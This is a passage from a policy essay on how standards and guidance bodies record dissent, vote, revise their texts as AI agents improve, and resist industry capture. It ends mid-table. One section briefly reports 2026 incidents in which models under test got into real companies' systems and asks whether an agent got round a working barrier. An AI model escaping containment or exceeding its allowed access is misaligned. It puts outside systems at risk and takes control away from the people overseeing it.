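The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) require their committees to respond to every comment and to reach consensus before sending a draft out for a vote. In their joint rules, ISO/IEC (2026) define consensus as general agreement, not necessarily unanimous, with no "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to take everyone's views into account and reconcile conflicting arguments.

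Opposition counts as sustained only if objectors raise it at a minuted meeting and maintain it, and if it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee has agreed. The objectors must also represent an important part of an affected interest. The committee's leaders decide whether an objection qualifies, and if it doesn't, they record it and carry on. They must try in good faith to resolve a qualifying objection, but they can go ahead if they fail.

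A vote differs from consensus because it counts members and ignores which interests they represent. Suppose 30 countries are writing a standard for AI in hospitals, and the only three delegations that speak for hospitals object. They would lose a vote by 27 to 3, but the chair would have good reason to treat their objection as sustained opposition. If ten countries instead had ten unrelated complaints, the chair might find consensus, but the draft could still fail the vote.

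A draft passes only if at least two-thirds of the votes cast by the committee's participating members are in favor and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative. A vote against counts only if it comes with technical reasons. A country can't make a yes vote conditional on changes to the text.

The rules are strictest at the final vote, when the committee can no longer make technical changes. ISO and IEC mark any comments "noted for future consideration" and keep them for the next review. The first edition of a standard can go up to five years before that review, so a good objection to an AI standard could wait that long, although the committee can start a revision sooner.

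Consumer groups and other organisations that take part as liaisons have no vote, but the committee must treat their comments the same way it treats a country's comments. The committee should not assume that a liaison's refusal to give its full backing is sustained opposition.

### The power grid's security standards

NERC's standards become mandatory in the United States once the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them, so they have more force than guidance, but a guidance group could use the same voting method. Voters belong to ten segments, including transmission owners, generators, large customers and government bodies, and join a separate ballot pool for each standard.

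NERC's *Standard Processes Manual* (2023) requires at least 75% of the ballot pool to respond and two-thirds of the weighted vote to be in favour. Drafting teams must try to resolve each relevant objection. As at ISO, a vote against counts only if the voter explains it. NERC used the same two thresholds in worked examples in March 2024.

Each segment normally has equal weight, however many members vote. The following numbers are invented, and use three segments instead of ten.

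| Segment (invented numbers) | For | Against | Share in favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission owners | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| Generators | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Large customers | 10 | 10 | 50% |
| Result if every vote counts equally | 74 | 26 | 74% |
| Result if every segment counts equally | | | 63.3% |

With a simple count, the standard passes with 74% of the vote. NERC would instead average the three groups' shares and get 63.3%, which is below the required two-thirds, so the standard fails. The transmission owners cast 60 of the 100 votes but can't pass the standard alone.

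The rule about explaining a negative vote can also change the result. If five of the ten large customers who voted against gave no reason, their votes would not be counted. The segment's share in favour would rise to 10 out of 15, the average would be 68.9%, and the standard would pass.

Equal weights could give a handful of voters too much power, so NERC gives a segment with fewer than ten votes a tenth of its normal weight for each vote. Suppose only five large customers vote, all against a standard, while 90% of voters in each of the other two segments support it. With equal weights, support would be 60%, and the five companies would block the standard. Under NERC's rule, their segment would have half its normal weight, and the standard would pass with 72%.

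Voters can also defeat a standard by not returning their ballots. In one hypothetical case in NERC's *Weighted Segment Voting Examples* (2024), a standard gets 83% of the weighted vote but fails because only 64% of the pool returned a ballot. Most of the voters who didn't respond are transmission owners.

The intruder detection standard went through several ballots. In January 2023, FERC ordered NERC to write requirements for monitoring traffic inside utilities' protected networks, with a deadline of 9 July 2024. Without this monitoring, an attacker who gets past the outer defences, for example through a compromised software supplier, might go unnoticed.

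The first draft won only 15% of the vote in January 2024, according to NYSRC's *NERC Reliability Standard Balloting Summary* (2024). NERC's *Project 2023-03 Internal Network Security Monitoring (INSM)* records two large changes the drafters then made. They wrote a separate standard instead of adding to an existing one, and they left out certain systems outside the protected network, including some that control who can log in or enter a building. Commenters unanimously supported leaving these systems out, but the new draft still failed in March, with 48.52% in favour, according to Ampere Industrial Security's *CIP-015*. After more rewording, a version passed in April, and NERC's board adopted it on 9 May.

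FERC can approve a standard, send it back, or order NERC to address a particular problem, but it can't write the text itself. In June 2025 it approved the standard and, in the same order, told NERC to extend it to the systems the drafters had left out, as Nozomi Networks' *Get Ready* explains. Voters passed the revision in March 2026. The original takes effect in October 2028 and the revised version replaces it a year later, according to Coyne's *Standards Update* (2026). The revised version will therefore take effect more than six and a half years after FERC's first order.

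NERC's rules on answering objections could not have prevented this gap, because no industry commenter objected to it. FERC noticed the gap because it reviews the text independently of the ballot. A group that writes AI guidance by consensus would need a similar outside check for questions on which all its members agree.

### Minority opinions and appeals

Members who lose the argument can sometimes publish their own text. In September 2023, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a US agency that reviews counter-terrorism programmes, split three to two in its report on a law that lets intelligence agencies collect foreigners' communications without individual warrants. The majority wanted a court to approve searches of that material for information about Americans. The two dissenters, Beth Williams and Richard DiZinno, published their reasons and their own recommendations with the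 report.

In April 2024 Congress renewed the law without a general warrant requirement, after an amendment to add one failed in the House on a tied vote. Congress might have decided the same way without the dissent, but lawmakers had a developed case for each side. The EU's medical device group lets members have their reasons for disagreeing recorded, which helps later drafters but helps outsiders less unless the group also publishes those reasons.

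Objectors may also be able to appeal to somebody other than the drafters. ISO and IEC faced four appeals in 2008 over Office Open XML, the file format that Microsoft developed for Word and Excel. In the first vote, in September 2007, 53% of participating members were in favour and 26% of all votes were against, so the draft missed both thresholds for approval, the second only narrowly.

Delegates then met in Geneva for five days to deal with roughly a thousand proposed changes. Several countries changed their votes afterwards, and the draft passed with 75% in favour and 14% against. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed, arguing among other things that the meeting had been too short to discuss most of the changes. In August 2008, ISO and IEC announced that the appeals did not have enough support on their management boards to proceed, and they published the standard that November.

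The appeals delayed publication by a few months and did not change the text. The boards that heard them drew their members from the national bodies that make up ISO and IEC, some of which had voted for the standard. An appeal is formally the strongest remedy, but its value depends on whether the people who hear it are independent.

### Refusing to sign

Some objectors reject the finished text. In July 2025, Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced that the company would not sign the EU's Code of Practice. He wrote that it created legal uncertainty and contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". His short statement did not go through the Code measure by measure, so the drafters could learn little from it about what to change.

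xAI's response was more specific. It signed the safety chapter, and called the copyright provisions an over-reach and other parts harmful to innovation. It could do this because the Code allows companies to sign chapters separately. Dividing a text in this way keeps a critic involved in part of the work, but it also lets a company sign only the parts that cost it least. Google signed all three chapters while publicly warning that the AI Act and the Code could slow AI development in Europe.

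Meta is still bound by the AI Act, so the AI Office can't ignore it, but an objector with less power can lose its influence by leaving. The digital rights group Access Now gave up its main influence in the Partnership on AI, a forum of companies and non-profits, when it left in October 2020. It said it had not seen the forum change the behaviour of its corporate members. Companies can usually leave with less loss of influence than campaigners can.

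A member can also stay and complain in public. In 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts to write ethics guidelines for AI. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger was one of the members asked to draft "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. His list included lethal autonomous weapons and the scoring of citizens by the state. The guidelines published in April 2019 called such uses "critical concerns" instead of red lines.

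Metzinger described the dispute in the newspaper *Der Tagesspiegel* as the guidelines came out. He said the chairman, a former Nokia executive, asked him to remove the phrase "non-negotiable", and then industry representatives and some other members insisted on dropping "red lines" altogether. He called the process "ethics washing" but considered the compromise the best text on the subject in the world. This is one participant's version, and the guidelines include no minority opinion to compare it with.

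The AI Act, which EU lawmakers adopted in 2024, bans some forms of social scoring but does not cover military uses, including autonomous weapons. A signed dissent in the 2019 guidelines would have given lawmakers the case for banning both, and let the industry members give their own reasons alongside it.

### What recording dissent costs

Recorded dissent is most useful to the people who revise a document. Suppose a group advises banks that one employee can monitor an AI agent that makes payments, and two members disagree. If the group publishes their reasons, the next drafters know what evidence to look for. With only the agreed advice to read, they may assume nobody questioned it.

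A company that has signed an objection may find it harder to concede later, especially if its lawyers expect the objection to turn up in court. Small firms may keep quiet if their regulator or biggest customer will read their comments. Taking anonymous comments on early drafts and asking for names only on the final text would reduce both problems.

Objections can also slow publication. According to Texas RE, a NERC standard on the computer models that predict how power plants behave failed two ballots in 2023, with 26.05% in favour in January and 43.85% in July. In February 2026, NERC's board accepted proposals for developing standards faster. Curry, a consultant, explains in *How Will the Modernization of Standards Processes and Procedures Affect Standards Development?* that a body of around 24 members would replace the large ballot pools, and that its vote would mainly confirm agreement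 reached earlier. Some utilities fear that the new process will put speed ahead of quality and produce standards that soon need revising. NERC scheduled a ballot on the new rules for 16 to 26 October.

NERC can also move quickly under its existing rules. On 16 July 2026 FERC ordered it to submit standards for data centres and other large computing sites by the end of the year. The first ballot closed on 18 September, and Walton (2026), in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, reported on 15 October that the standards had passed the final ballot. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reported that NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November. NERC had started work before the order, but its speed also suggests that a firm deadline matters at least as much as the voting rules.

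Most of the delay comes from winning over enough objectors, which takes new drafts and new votes. Writing down their reasons takes far less time. A standing group on AI agents could therefore publish its advice on a fixed date with short signed objections attached, and require the drafters of the next version to answer them.

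## Can the groups keep pace with AI agents?

A group that publishes on a fixed schedule still has to decide how often to publish. Most publishers of guidance on AI and security leave more than a year between versions, and some leave many years. The evidence behind a version is older than the version itself, but publishers seldom state when they stopped collecting it. The lags below are therefore approximate and are measured from the nearest dated step, such as a draft or a request for comments.

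| Document | Time between versions | Drafting lag |
|---|---|---|
| US model risk guidance | 15 years (April 2011 to April 2026) | Not known |
| NIST Cybersecurity Framework | 70 months (April 2018 to February 2024) | Up to 24 months, from the request for information |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 46 months since January 2023, with no second version | Not known |
| Payment card standard | 26 months (March 2022 to June 2024) | Up to three years of comments, for version 4.0 |
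| EU Code of Practice | Up to 24 months; first review due by July 2027 | Up to nine months |
| MindForge texts | 22 months (May 2024 to March 2026) | About six months, for the white paper |
| NIST attack taxonomy | About 20 months (March 2025 to the November 2026 draft) | Not known |
| OWASP top ten for language models | 15 months (August 2023 to November 2024); no newer edition by September 2026 | Not known |
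| FDA device cybersecurity guidance | 8 months (June 2025 to February 2026), after gaps of 21 months and almost nine years | 15 months from draft to final text, for the June 2025 edition |
| MITRE ATT&CK | About 6 months | Not known |
| JMLSG guidance | No fixed interval | About three months, from the 2026 consultation |

American bank regulators left AI agents out of their guidance of 17 April 2026. The OCC issued a framework that covers them 201 days later, on 4 November. In between, regulators signalled that generative and agentic AI were moving too fast for definitive guidance, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026). To get around this, the OCC wrote its framework for its own examiners and expects to keep revising it. It also issued the framework alone, whereas three agencies had to agree on the April guidance.

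### A simple model of ageing

Suppose the length of the tasks agents can complete doubles every d months. A group publishes a document based on evidence that is already L months old (the drafting lag) and replaces it T months later (the revision interval). Just before the replacement, the evidence is T + L months old, and agents can complete tasks 2^((T+L)/d) times as long as they could when it was collected.

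If the doubling time is six months, a group that revises its guidance every two years with a one-year lag is relying on evidence that is 36 months old by the end of the interval. That is six doublings, or a factor of 64. If the group revises every six months with a three-month lag, the evidence is nine months old by the end of the interval, which is one and a half doublings, or a factor of about 2.8.

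Agents have lately been improving faster than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time of this length at 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023 and 89 since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November. The latest doubling time is about 3.6 months, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which relays the figure from The Information. Recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

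| Doubling time | Factor with a two-year interval and one-year lag | Factor with a six-month interval and three-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 48 | 2.6 |
| 6 months (illustration) | 64 | 2.8 |
| 131 days (METR, since 2023) | 330 | 4.3 |
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 1,024 | 5.7 |
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | About 5,100 | 8.4 |

If the drafters had studied agents that could do a week's work, the slower group's readers would be applying the text to agents that could do about 20 years' work, though a trend extended that far isn't reliable. The quicker group's readers would be applying it to agents that could do five to six weeks' work, which is a more believable forecast and still a big change. At the latest rate, task length would have grown about three and a half times even in the 201 days between the two bank documents.

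The formula also shows how often a group would have to publish. To keep the factor at four or below with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the interval and the lag together can't exceed 7.2 months. JMLSG, which took about three months from consultation to publication this year, would have to start a new version almost as soon as it finished the last one.

Shortening the lag helps readers more than shortening the interval between publications by the same amount. With a lag of L months and an interval of T months, the evidence is L months old on the day of publication and L + T months old when the next edition is due, so its average age is L + T/2. Cutting a month from the lag lowers the average age by a month, while cutting a month from the interval lowers it by half a month. A group with a one-year lag would be ten times behind on the day of publication, however often it published.

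### How reliable is the doubling time?

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and research, and the human times are often estimates. In the January set, people had timed only five of the 31 tasks rated at eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for this uncertainty and for failed human attempts in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. The task lengths could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

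The model depends only on the doubling time, because an error that affects old and new agents equally cancels out. A 10% error in the 3.6-month doubling time would still put the slow group's factor anywhere from about 550 to 2,200, compared with 4.8 to 6.9 for the quick group.

A factor of 64 also doesn't mean that a task is 64 times harder. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical analysis of METR's data, Fithian (2026) finds that tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them thirty. Going from three minutes to thirty is therefore much easier for AI than going from thirty minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The early part of METR's trend probably overstates how much agents changed.

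The most serious objection concerns work outside the tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the estimated task lengths were 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those at Google. A constant gap would cancel out like any other error in level, but Naam also found that task lengths at OpenAI grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predicted. If the real doubling time were twelve months, the slow group's factor would be 8 and the quick group's 1.7. Guidance for ordinary offices would then need revision far less often than METR's chart suggests.

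Evidence also suggests that the pace is increasing. METR's separate report on Anthropic, published on 5 November, found capabilities advancing at roughly twice the rate seen between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the report; "RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up its own development. If the doubling time fell to 1.8 months, even the quick group would fall behind by a factor of 32 before each new version.

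A standing group doesn't have to settle this argument, but its schedule shouldn't depend on the slowest estimate being right. It could also set different schedules for different kinds of work. METR added tasks that require judgement to its November tests, including one in which models designed evaluations for METR's own research, and none of the results was good enough for METR to use. Advice on agents that write software, where a computer can often check the result, may therefore go out of date sooner than advice on agents that weigh up complaints.

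### Which controls go out of date

Some safeguards remain useful as agents become able to work for longer. A bank has the same reason to name an executive responsible for each agent whether the agent works for five minutes or a month.

| Control | What changes as agents improve | How fast it ages |
|---|---|---|
| Named person accountable for each agent | Very little | Slowly |
| Logs of the agent's actions | The logs get longer, so staff need better ways to review them | Slowly, apart from the review method |
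| Separate identity and limited permissions | The list of tools that need limits | Slowly |
| Human approval of important actions | The number of approvals may overwhelm the reviewers | Depends on volume |
| Human approval at the end of each task | Each approval covers more unseen work | Quickly |
| Specific capability tests | Agents pass them all, so the results stop being informative | Quickly |
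| Lists of known attacks | Attackers find new methods | Quickly |

The wording of a human approval rule affects whether it still works as agents take on longer tasks. Suppose a hospital requires an employee to approve an agent's work at the end of each task. The employee can check most of the work if the task would take a person an hour, but after a task that would take a person a week, the employee sees one finished result and perhaps thousands of steps. A rule that an employee must approve any change to a patient's medication avoids this problem because it applies to the action, however long the task is.

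The OCC's framework follows similar logic. Newsroom America reports that a bank's controls may become stricter as the consequences of an agent's failure or misuse grow. That advice will still make sense for much more capable agents.

Tests are at the other extreme. METR published its original method in March 2025. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer. METR acknowledged that the newest models still failed relatively few of the tasks, and it added harder ones in November. Even an organisation that specialises in testing AI has had to renew its tests about every ten months. If a regulator listed approved tests in a document meant to last five years, companies would end up running tests that agents had long since passed.

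### Stable principles and fast annexes

Guidance that avoided dates and lists altogether would be of little use to many readers. If the guidance on a payment agent is to "manage security risks appropriately", a large bank can employ specialists to work out what that means, but a shop with one part-time technician probably can't. An auditor would also struggle to show that anyone had failed to follow it. If the guidance is to test the agent against ten named attacks, the shop and the auditor both know what to do, but the list will be incomplete once criminals invent a new attack.

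The usual compromise is to put principles in a main text that changes slowly and details in annexes that change quickly. For a payment agent, the main text might require a company to be able to stop the agent and recover from its mistakes. The annex would give this month's advice on which attacks to test, how large a payment needs a person's approval, and what to check when the vendor updates the model. NIST already does something like this by citing attack catalogues in its AI profile, and so does MAS by leaving the practical detail to the MindForge handbook.

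The group could take full public comment on the main text every few years and publish a new annex every six months. It would need a rule about what may go in an annex, because if drafters could add duties there, companies could face new requirements without a proper chance to object. If annexes only show current ways to meet a duty in the main text, a company can still use another method, and the group can publish without a long transition period. Examiners may still come to treat the examples as requirements, a complaint banks have long made about guidance in general.

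Annexes also need to identify the version of any outside test they use. Suppose an annex had called for extra safeguards on models that could complete tasks of more than three hours, as measured by METR. METR measured OpenAI's GPT-5 at 2 hours 18 minutes on its original tasks and 3 hours 34 minutes on the revised set, so the model would have crossed the threshold without changing.

Principles can go out of date too. The American model risk guidance relies on a validation method that suits loan models better than agents, and a group that reviewed only its annexes would miss that kind of problem.

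### Documents that state when they expire

A fixed schedule can be too slow after a sudden change and create unnecessary work when little has happened. One alternative is to write the conditions for a revision into the document. Zietsman takes this idea from DO-330, the aviation standard for qualifying the software tools that engineers use in certifying aircraft systems.

Under DO-330, a tool's approval lapses unless the manufacturer can show that it is still valid. The manufacturer can reuse a qualified tool if the tool, its requirements and its operating environment are all unchanged. If only the environment changes, the manufacturer must show that the new one is equivalent. If the tool itself changes, the manufacturer must analyse the effects and requalify the affected parts.

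Zietsman proposes that documents governing AI should work the same way. Each would list the events that end its validity, set a date after which it needs revalidation even if none of those events has happened, and name who is responsible for starting the review. The proposal mainly concerns documents that companies write for their own agents, such as instructions and internal policies.

Regulators would have to adapt it, because a lapse in guidance has different effects from a lapse in a tool's qualification. When a tool loses its qualification, the manufacturer can't rely on it and has a strong reason to get it approved again. When guidance lapses, companies may have less to follow, and those that found it strict may be glad. Rules at least as strict should therefore apply when guidance lapses. For example, an annex might let banks monitor small payments instead of approving each one, but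 only until 30 June. If the group hadn't renewed it by then, banks would go back to approving every payment, so those that wanted to keep the concession would help finish the review.

The group would also have to choose its triggers carefully. If the annex lapsed whenever agents could complete tasks twice as long as those it was written for, the group would have to renew it every 3.6 months at the current rate of progress. If the trigger were four times as long, it would have to renew the annex every 7.2 months. A major model release would be a poor trigger on its own, because developers release several a year and many change little that matters to a particular bank.

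In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose expiry conditions for audits of frontier AI companies. An audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks, so auditors should state the assumptions behind them and withdraw the conclusions automatically when a key assumption fails. Governance and safety culture, which change slowly, would get periodic reviews. A major release or serious incident would trigger its own review, and software would continuously monitor things that can change overnight, such as a system's settings.

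A guidance group could sort its own text in the same way, but continuous monitoring is easier for an auditor with access to one company than for a group that advises thousands. The group needs others to report problems to it.

### Did guidance change after the 2026 incidents?

Before the White House Accord, companies disclosed incidents, including some in which models under test entered real companies' systems. These incidents give some idea of how guidance writers respond when agents do something the existing text may not cover.

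The clearest response was the Accord, which came about two months after the first disclosure and commits the companies to monitor their models for hacking. But it was a new document, and the standards for how to do the monitoring are still to come.

Existing documents are harder to connect to the incidents. The EU's Code of Practice had not changed by September, though its rule on near misses may have led companies to revise their own frameworks. The OCC's framework and NIST's draft taxonomy of attacks, which focuses on agents, both came out in November. But NIST had been asking the public about threats to agents since January, and publication after an incident is weak evidence that the incident caused it. The OCC does not list incidents among its reasons for future revisions.

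An event trigger would at least have forced each group to publish a decision, even if only to change nothing. To decide well, the drafters would need to know what went wrong. The existing advice on isolating networks might be enough if somebody had left a test environment connected to the internet, but the group might have to rewrite its advice on barriers if an agent had found a way round a working one.

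Few countries have a reliable way to collect such facts. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, assessed 24 countries from public information up to the end of August. At most seven (fewer than 30%) had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

Insurers could supply some of the missing information. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers build a shared database of AI incidents and consider requiring a structured forensic report before settling a major claim. They also want governments to require disclosure of severe incidents, and NIST to run a voluntary, anonymous reporting scheme modelled on the one NASA runs for aviation. Standards bodies would then update their standards as trends emerged. Insurers have reason to want this because their usual method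 of pricing risk from past losses falls behind when agents change quickly.

### Faster drafting

Groups can also try to write faster. Other agencies could follow the OCC in using AI, for instance to compare versions, check references and sort comments by topic. NIST spent three months on the comments on its AI profile, which suggests there is time to save. But companies can use the same tools to send longer comments more cheaply, and somebody still has to decide which objections are right. METR's results on tasks that need judgement suggest that AI is less ready to help with that decision, although Faisal notes that one recent model reached what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations.

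NIST has tried another way to save time on formal standards. In a pilot project that began in 2025, it gathers public input and writes a "zero draft" of an AI standard, then passes the text to a private standards body to develop further. The body's committee starts with a complete proposal, so it can spend its first meetings on the substance. After that it follows its normal procedure for comments, objections and votes.

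At the current doubling time, each month a group saves on drafting makes its text about 18% less out of date by the model's measure. Halving a two-year revision interval would cut that measure tenfold. Both are worth doing, but the power grid's security standard, which passed only on its third ballot, shows that most of the time can go to reaching agreement. A better writing tool might have produced the second draft in an afternoon, but the utilities would still have had to decide whether they could accept it.

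## Does the guidance drift toward what suits industry?

A standing group has to win over the companies that will use its guidance, and the easiest way to do that is to ask less of them. Over several editions, small concessions could add up to a much weaker text. But companies also find real mistakes, which the group should fix. Readers who see only the finished guidance usually can't tell whether a change was a concession or a correction.

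### What counts as capture

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in 1971. He argued that industries often want regulation, and generally acquire it and use it for their own benefit. One of his examples was state limits on the weight of trucks, which helped railways by restricting their competitors. Someone who follows Stigler would look for strict guidance that large companies can afford to comply with and small ones can't.

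Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), use a wider definition. They say capture occurs when an industry deliberately and repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This covers weakening rules as well as using them against rivals. They also distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, from weak capture, which makes regulation less useful but still worth keeping.

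By this standard, a critic has to show that the text changed in industry's favour, that industry's efforts caused the change, and that the change left the public worse off. The FDA's decision to stop asking device makers for a list of hardware probably meets only the first two conditions. Hospitals kept most of the benefit, so the change looks more like a correction than capture.

The public's loss is often the hardest part to establish, because people disagree about what regulation is for. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, asked AI policy experts what regulation of general-purpose AI should achieve and got 14 goals. Experts mentioned preventing harm in 15 of the 17 interviews, but only a few mentioned each of the other goals, such as innovation, fairness or privacy. Experts may therefore disagree about whether a particular change is a loss to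 the public.

### What researchers have found

Most of the statistical evidence comes from American rule-making, where agencies publish both the comments they receive and the final rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They found that business commenters, but not others, had an important influence on the final rules. This influence grew with businesses' share of the commenters.

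In *Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (2006), Susan Webb Yackee studied 40 rules and 1,444 comments from interest groups. She found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was paying attention, while the president's attention made no such difference. That is a warning for working groups that put their details in technical annexes, because few lawmakers will follow an annex that changes every six months.

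Later research suggests that agencies respond to business less than their own documents imply. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Love of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. In about two-thirds of the cases where an agency cited a comment, it made no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited and then rejected comments from well-resourced groups, which Love explains as a way to make rules easier to defend in court. Counting citations would therefore overestimate commenters' influence.

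Companies can also lobby outside the comment process. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews important rules before agencies issue them, and outsiders can ask for a meeting. The Center for Progressive Reform's *New Research Affirms that Corporate Interest Lobbying at OIRA Holds Sway* reports that 65% of the people at these meetings represented regulated industries and 12% represented public interest groups. Rules that were the subject of a meeting were 29% more likely to change. However, the center campaigns for stronger regulation, and the meetings may not have caused the changes, because lobbyists may ask for meetings mainly about rules that are already likely to change.

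The official record of these reviews notes only whether a rule changed, so a moved comma counts as much as a deleted duty, as Haeder and Yackee (2015) point out in *Influence and the Administrative Process*. They looked at the content of the changes and wrote on the LSE's blog (2015) that lobbying, particularly by business, was associated with larger changes to final rules. This is a correlation, but it covers a review stage that judges and scholars tend to overlook.

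Researchers disagree about how much banks influence the Basel Committee, where central banks and bank supervisors set international standards for how much capital banks must hold. In the 2004 Basel II agreement, the committee let large banks use their own risk models to calculate part of the requirement. Ranjit Lall argued in *From Failure to Failure* (2012) that large international banks got their way by reaching the regulators first. Kevin Young found in *Transnational Regulatory Capture?* (2012) that banks had plenty of access but that the committee often resisted what they wanted. If Lall is right, who talks to the drafters before a first draft exists matters a great deal.

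### Studies of AI policy

In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues interviewed congressional staff, academics and people from think tanks and advocacy groups. None of the interviewees worked for a developer of general-purpose AI at the time. The table shows the channels of influence that the experts named most often.

| Channel | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Setting the agenda, for example by deciding which risks officials discuss | 15 |
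| Direct advocacy, such as private meetings | 13 |
| Funding and shaping academic research | 10 |
| Withholding or selecting information | 9 |
| The social or technical status of company executives | 7 |
| The media | 7 |

Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many worried about its influence. They mainly feared weak regulation or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, which was Stigler's concern, and one of them thought this made little sense when a single training run can cost a billion dollars. The sample was small, and the researchers found some of the experts through personal referrals. The interviews are better evidence of what informed people worry about than of how often companies succeed in shaping policy.

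An expert from a technical research organisation called "industry consensus" by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. A standing working group made up mostly of companies produces that kind of consensus, and a regulator may find it hard to reject a text that twenty firms have already agreed on.

Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026), in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, sorted corporate influence into 27 patterns and found 249 instances in 100 news articles about the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. The most common patterns were arguing that regulation stifles innovation, and evading existing laws on matters such as copyright and privacy or interpreting them in disputed ways. News coverage of big political events probably overrepresents public fights. Arguing against a rule also isn't capture unless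 the company succeeds and the public loses.

Tran and colleagues used a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 substantial responses to 40 American requests for comment related to AI. At equal length, comments from universities, governments, civil society and trade associations had 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as comments from individual businesses. Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did.

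About half of the business comments cited the company's own work, a share that did not differ reliably from other groups'. When companies cited their own research, 64% of the papers had not yet been peer reviewed, compared with 39% for universities. Trade associations cited laws and government documents much more than their members did, which suggests a division of labour.

The researchers conclude that companies are unlikely to capture regulators through the information in public comments alone. This is reasonable, but they did not measure whether the comments changed anything. A company may cite little because officials already treat it as the authority on its own systems, or because it makes its case in meetings.

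### Two versions of the American bank guidance

American bank regulators loosened their model risk guidance in April 2026. The table compares the new wording with that of the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011).

| Subject | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic, financial or mathematical theories | Only complex methods, and no longer those based on mathematical theories alone |
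| Regular review | Every model, at least once a year | No fixed interval |
| Who validates a model | Generally people who did not build it, do not use it and have no stake in the result | Quality depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure" |
| Use before validation | Where validation is not feasible, for example because data are scarce | Also where there is an urgent business need |
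| Severe flaws | Reject the model | Consider adjusting or rebuilding a model that performs badly |
| The board | Approves policies every year | Clear roles and accountability |
| Departing from the guidance | No disclaimer; refers to "supervisory expectations" | "will not result in supervisory criticism" |

The regulators also softened their language. In 2011 they wrote about what banks "should" do, but in 2026 they mostly described what "sound practice" involves. The law firm Orrick, in *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), notes that the regulators cut detailed passages on checking computer code and tracking how often staff override a model.

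The line on supervisory criticism changes less than it seems. In a footnote to it, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies cite their existing rules on the role of guidance, so examiners already had reason not to treat a departure as a violation. Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that in 2021 the agencies had described the 2011 guidance as nonbinding. The agencies also kept effective challenge, including "sufficient independence", and still expect banks to validate most models before first use.

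Still, the text moved in the industry's favour, though it is much harder to show that banks caused the change. The agencies gave industry feedback as one reason, but according to Sullivan & Cromwell they took no public comments before issuing either version, so outsiders have no comment letters to compare with the result. Orrick describes feedback that banks, especially community banks, were applying the old guidance more rigidly than the regulators had intended.

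Orrick also describes the revision as part of a wider effort by the agencies to make supervision less prescriptive. The administration that took office in January 2025 favoured lighter regulation in many fields. The FDA, for example, loosened its guidance on wellness devices three months before the bank regulators acted. No standing group wrote either text, so guidance can weaken without one. But a change of government does not rule out industry influence, since companies also fund campaigns and lobby new officials. Four of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named donations and gifts as an important channel of influence.

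Whether the public lost out depends on the change. Dropping the annual review of a small bank's low-stakes models probably corrected an overly strict expectation, since the OCC had already told community banks that they need not validate their models every year.

The weaker wording on independence is harder to defend. The 2011 drafters wanted separation because it gives validators better incentives, since a validator who reports to the person who built the model has a reason to go easy on it. A bank might save money by merging its development and validation teams, but its customers and the deposit insurance fund could share the cost of a bad model. Nearly eight months after the change, it is too early to know whether banks have merged these teams or whether doing so has led to more errors.

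### Successive drafts of the EU Code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a better test, because its drafters published three drafts before the final text of July 2025. The table compares parts of the safety rules in the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) with the final version.

| Subject | First draft, November 2024 | Final text, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
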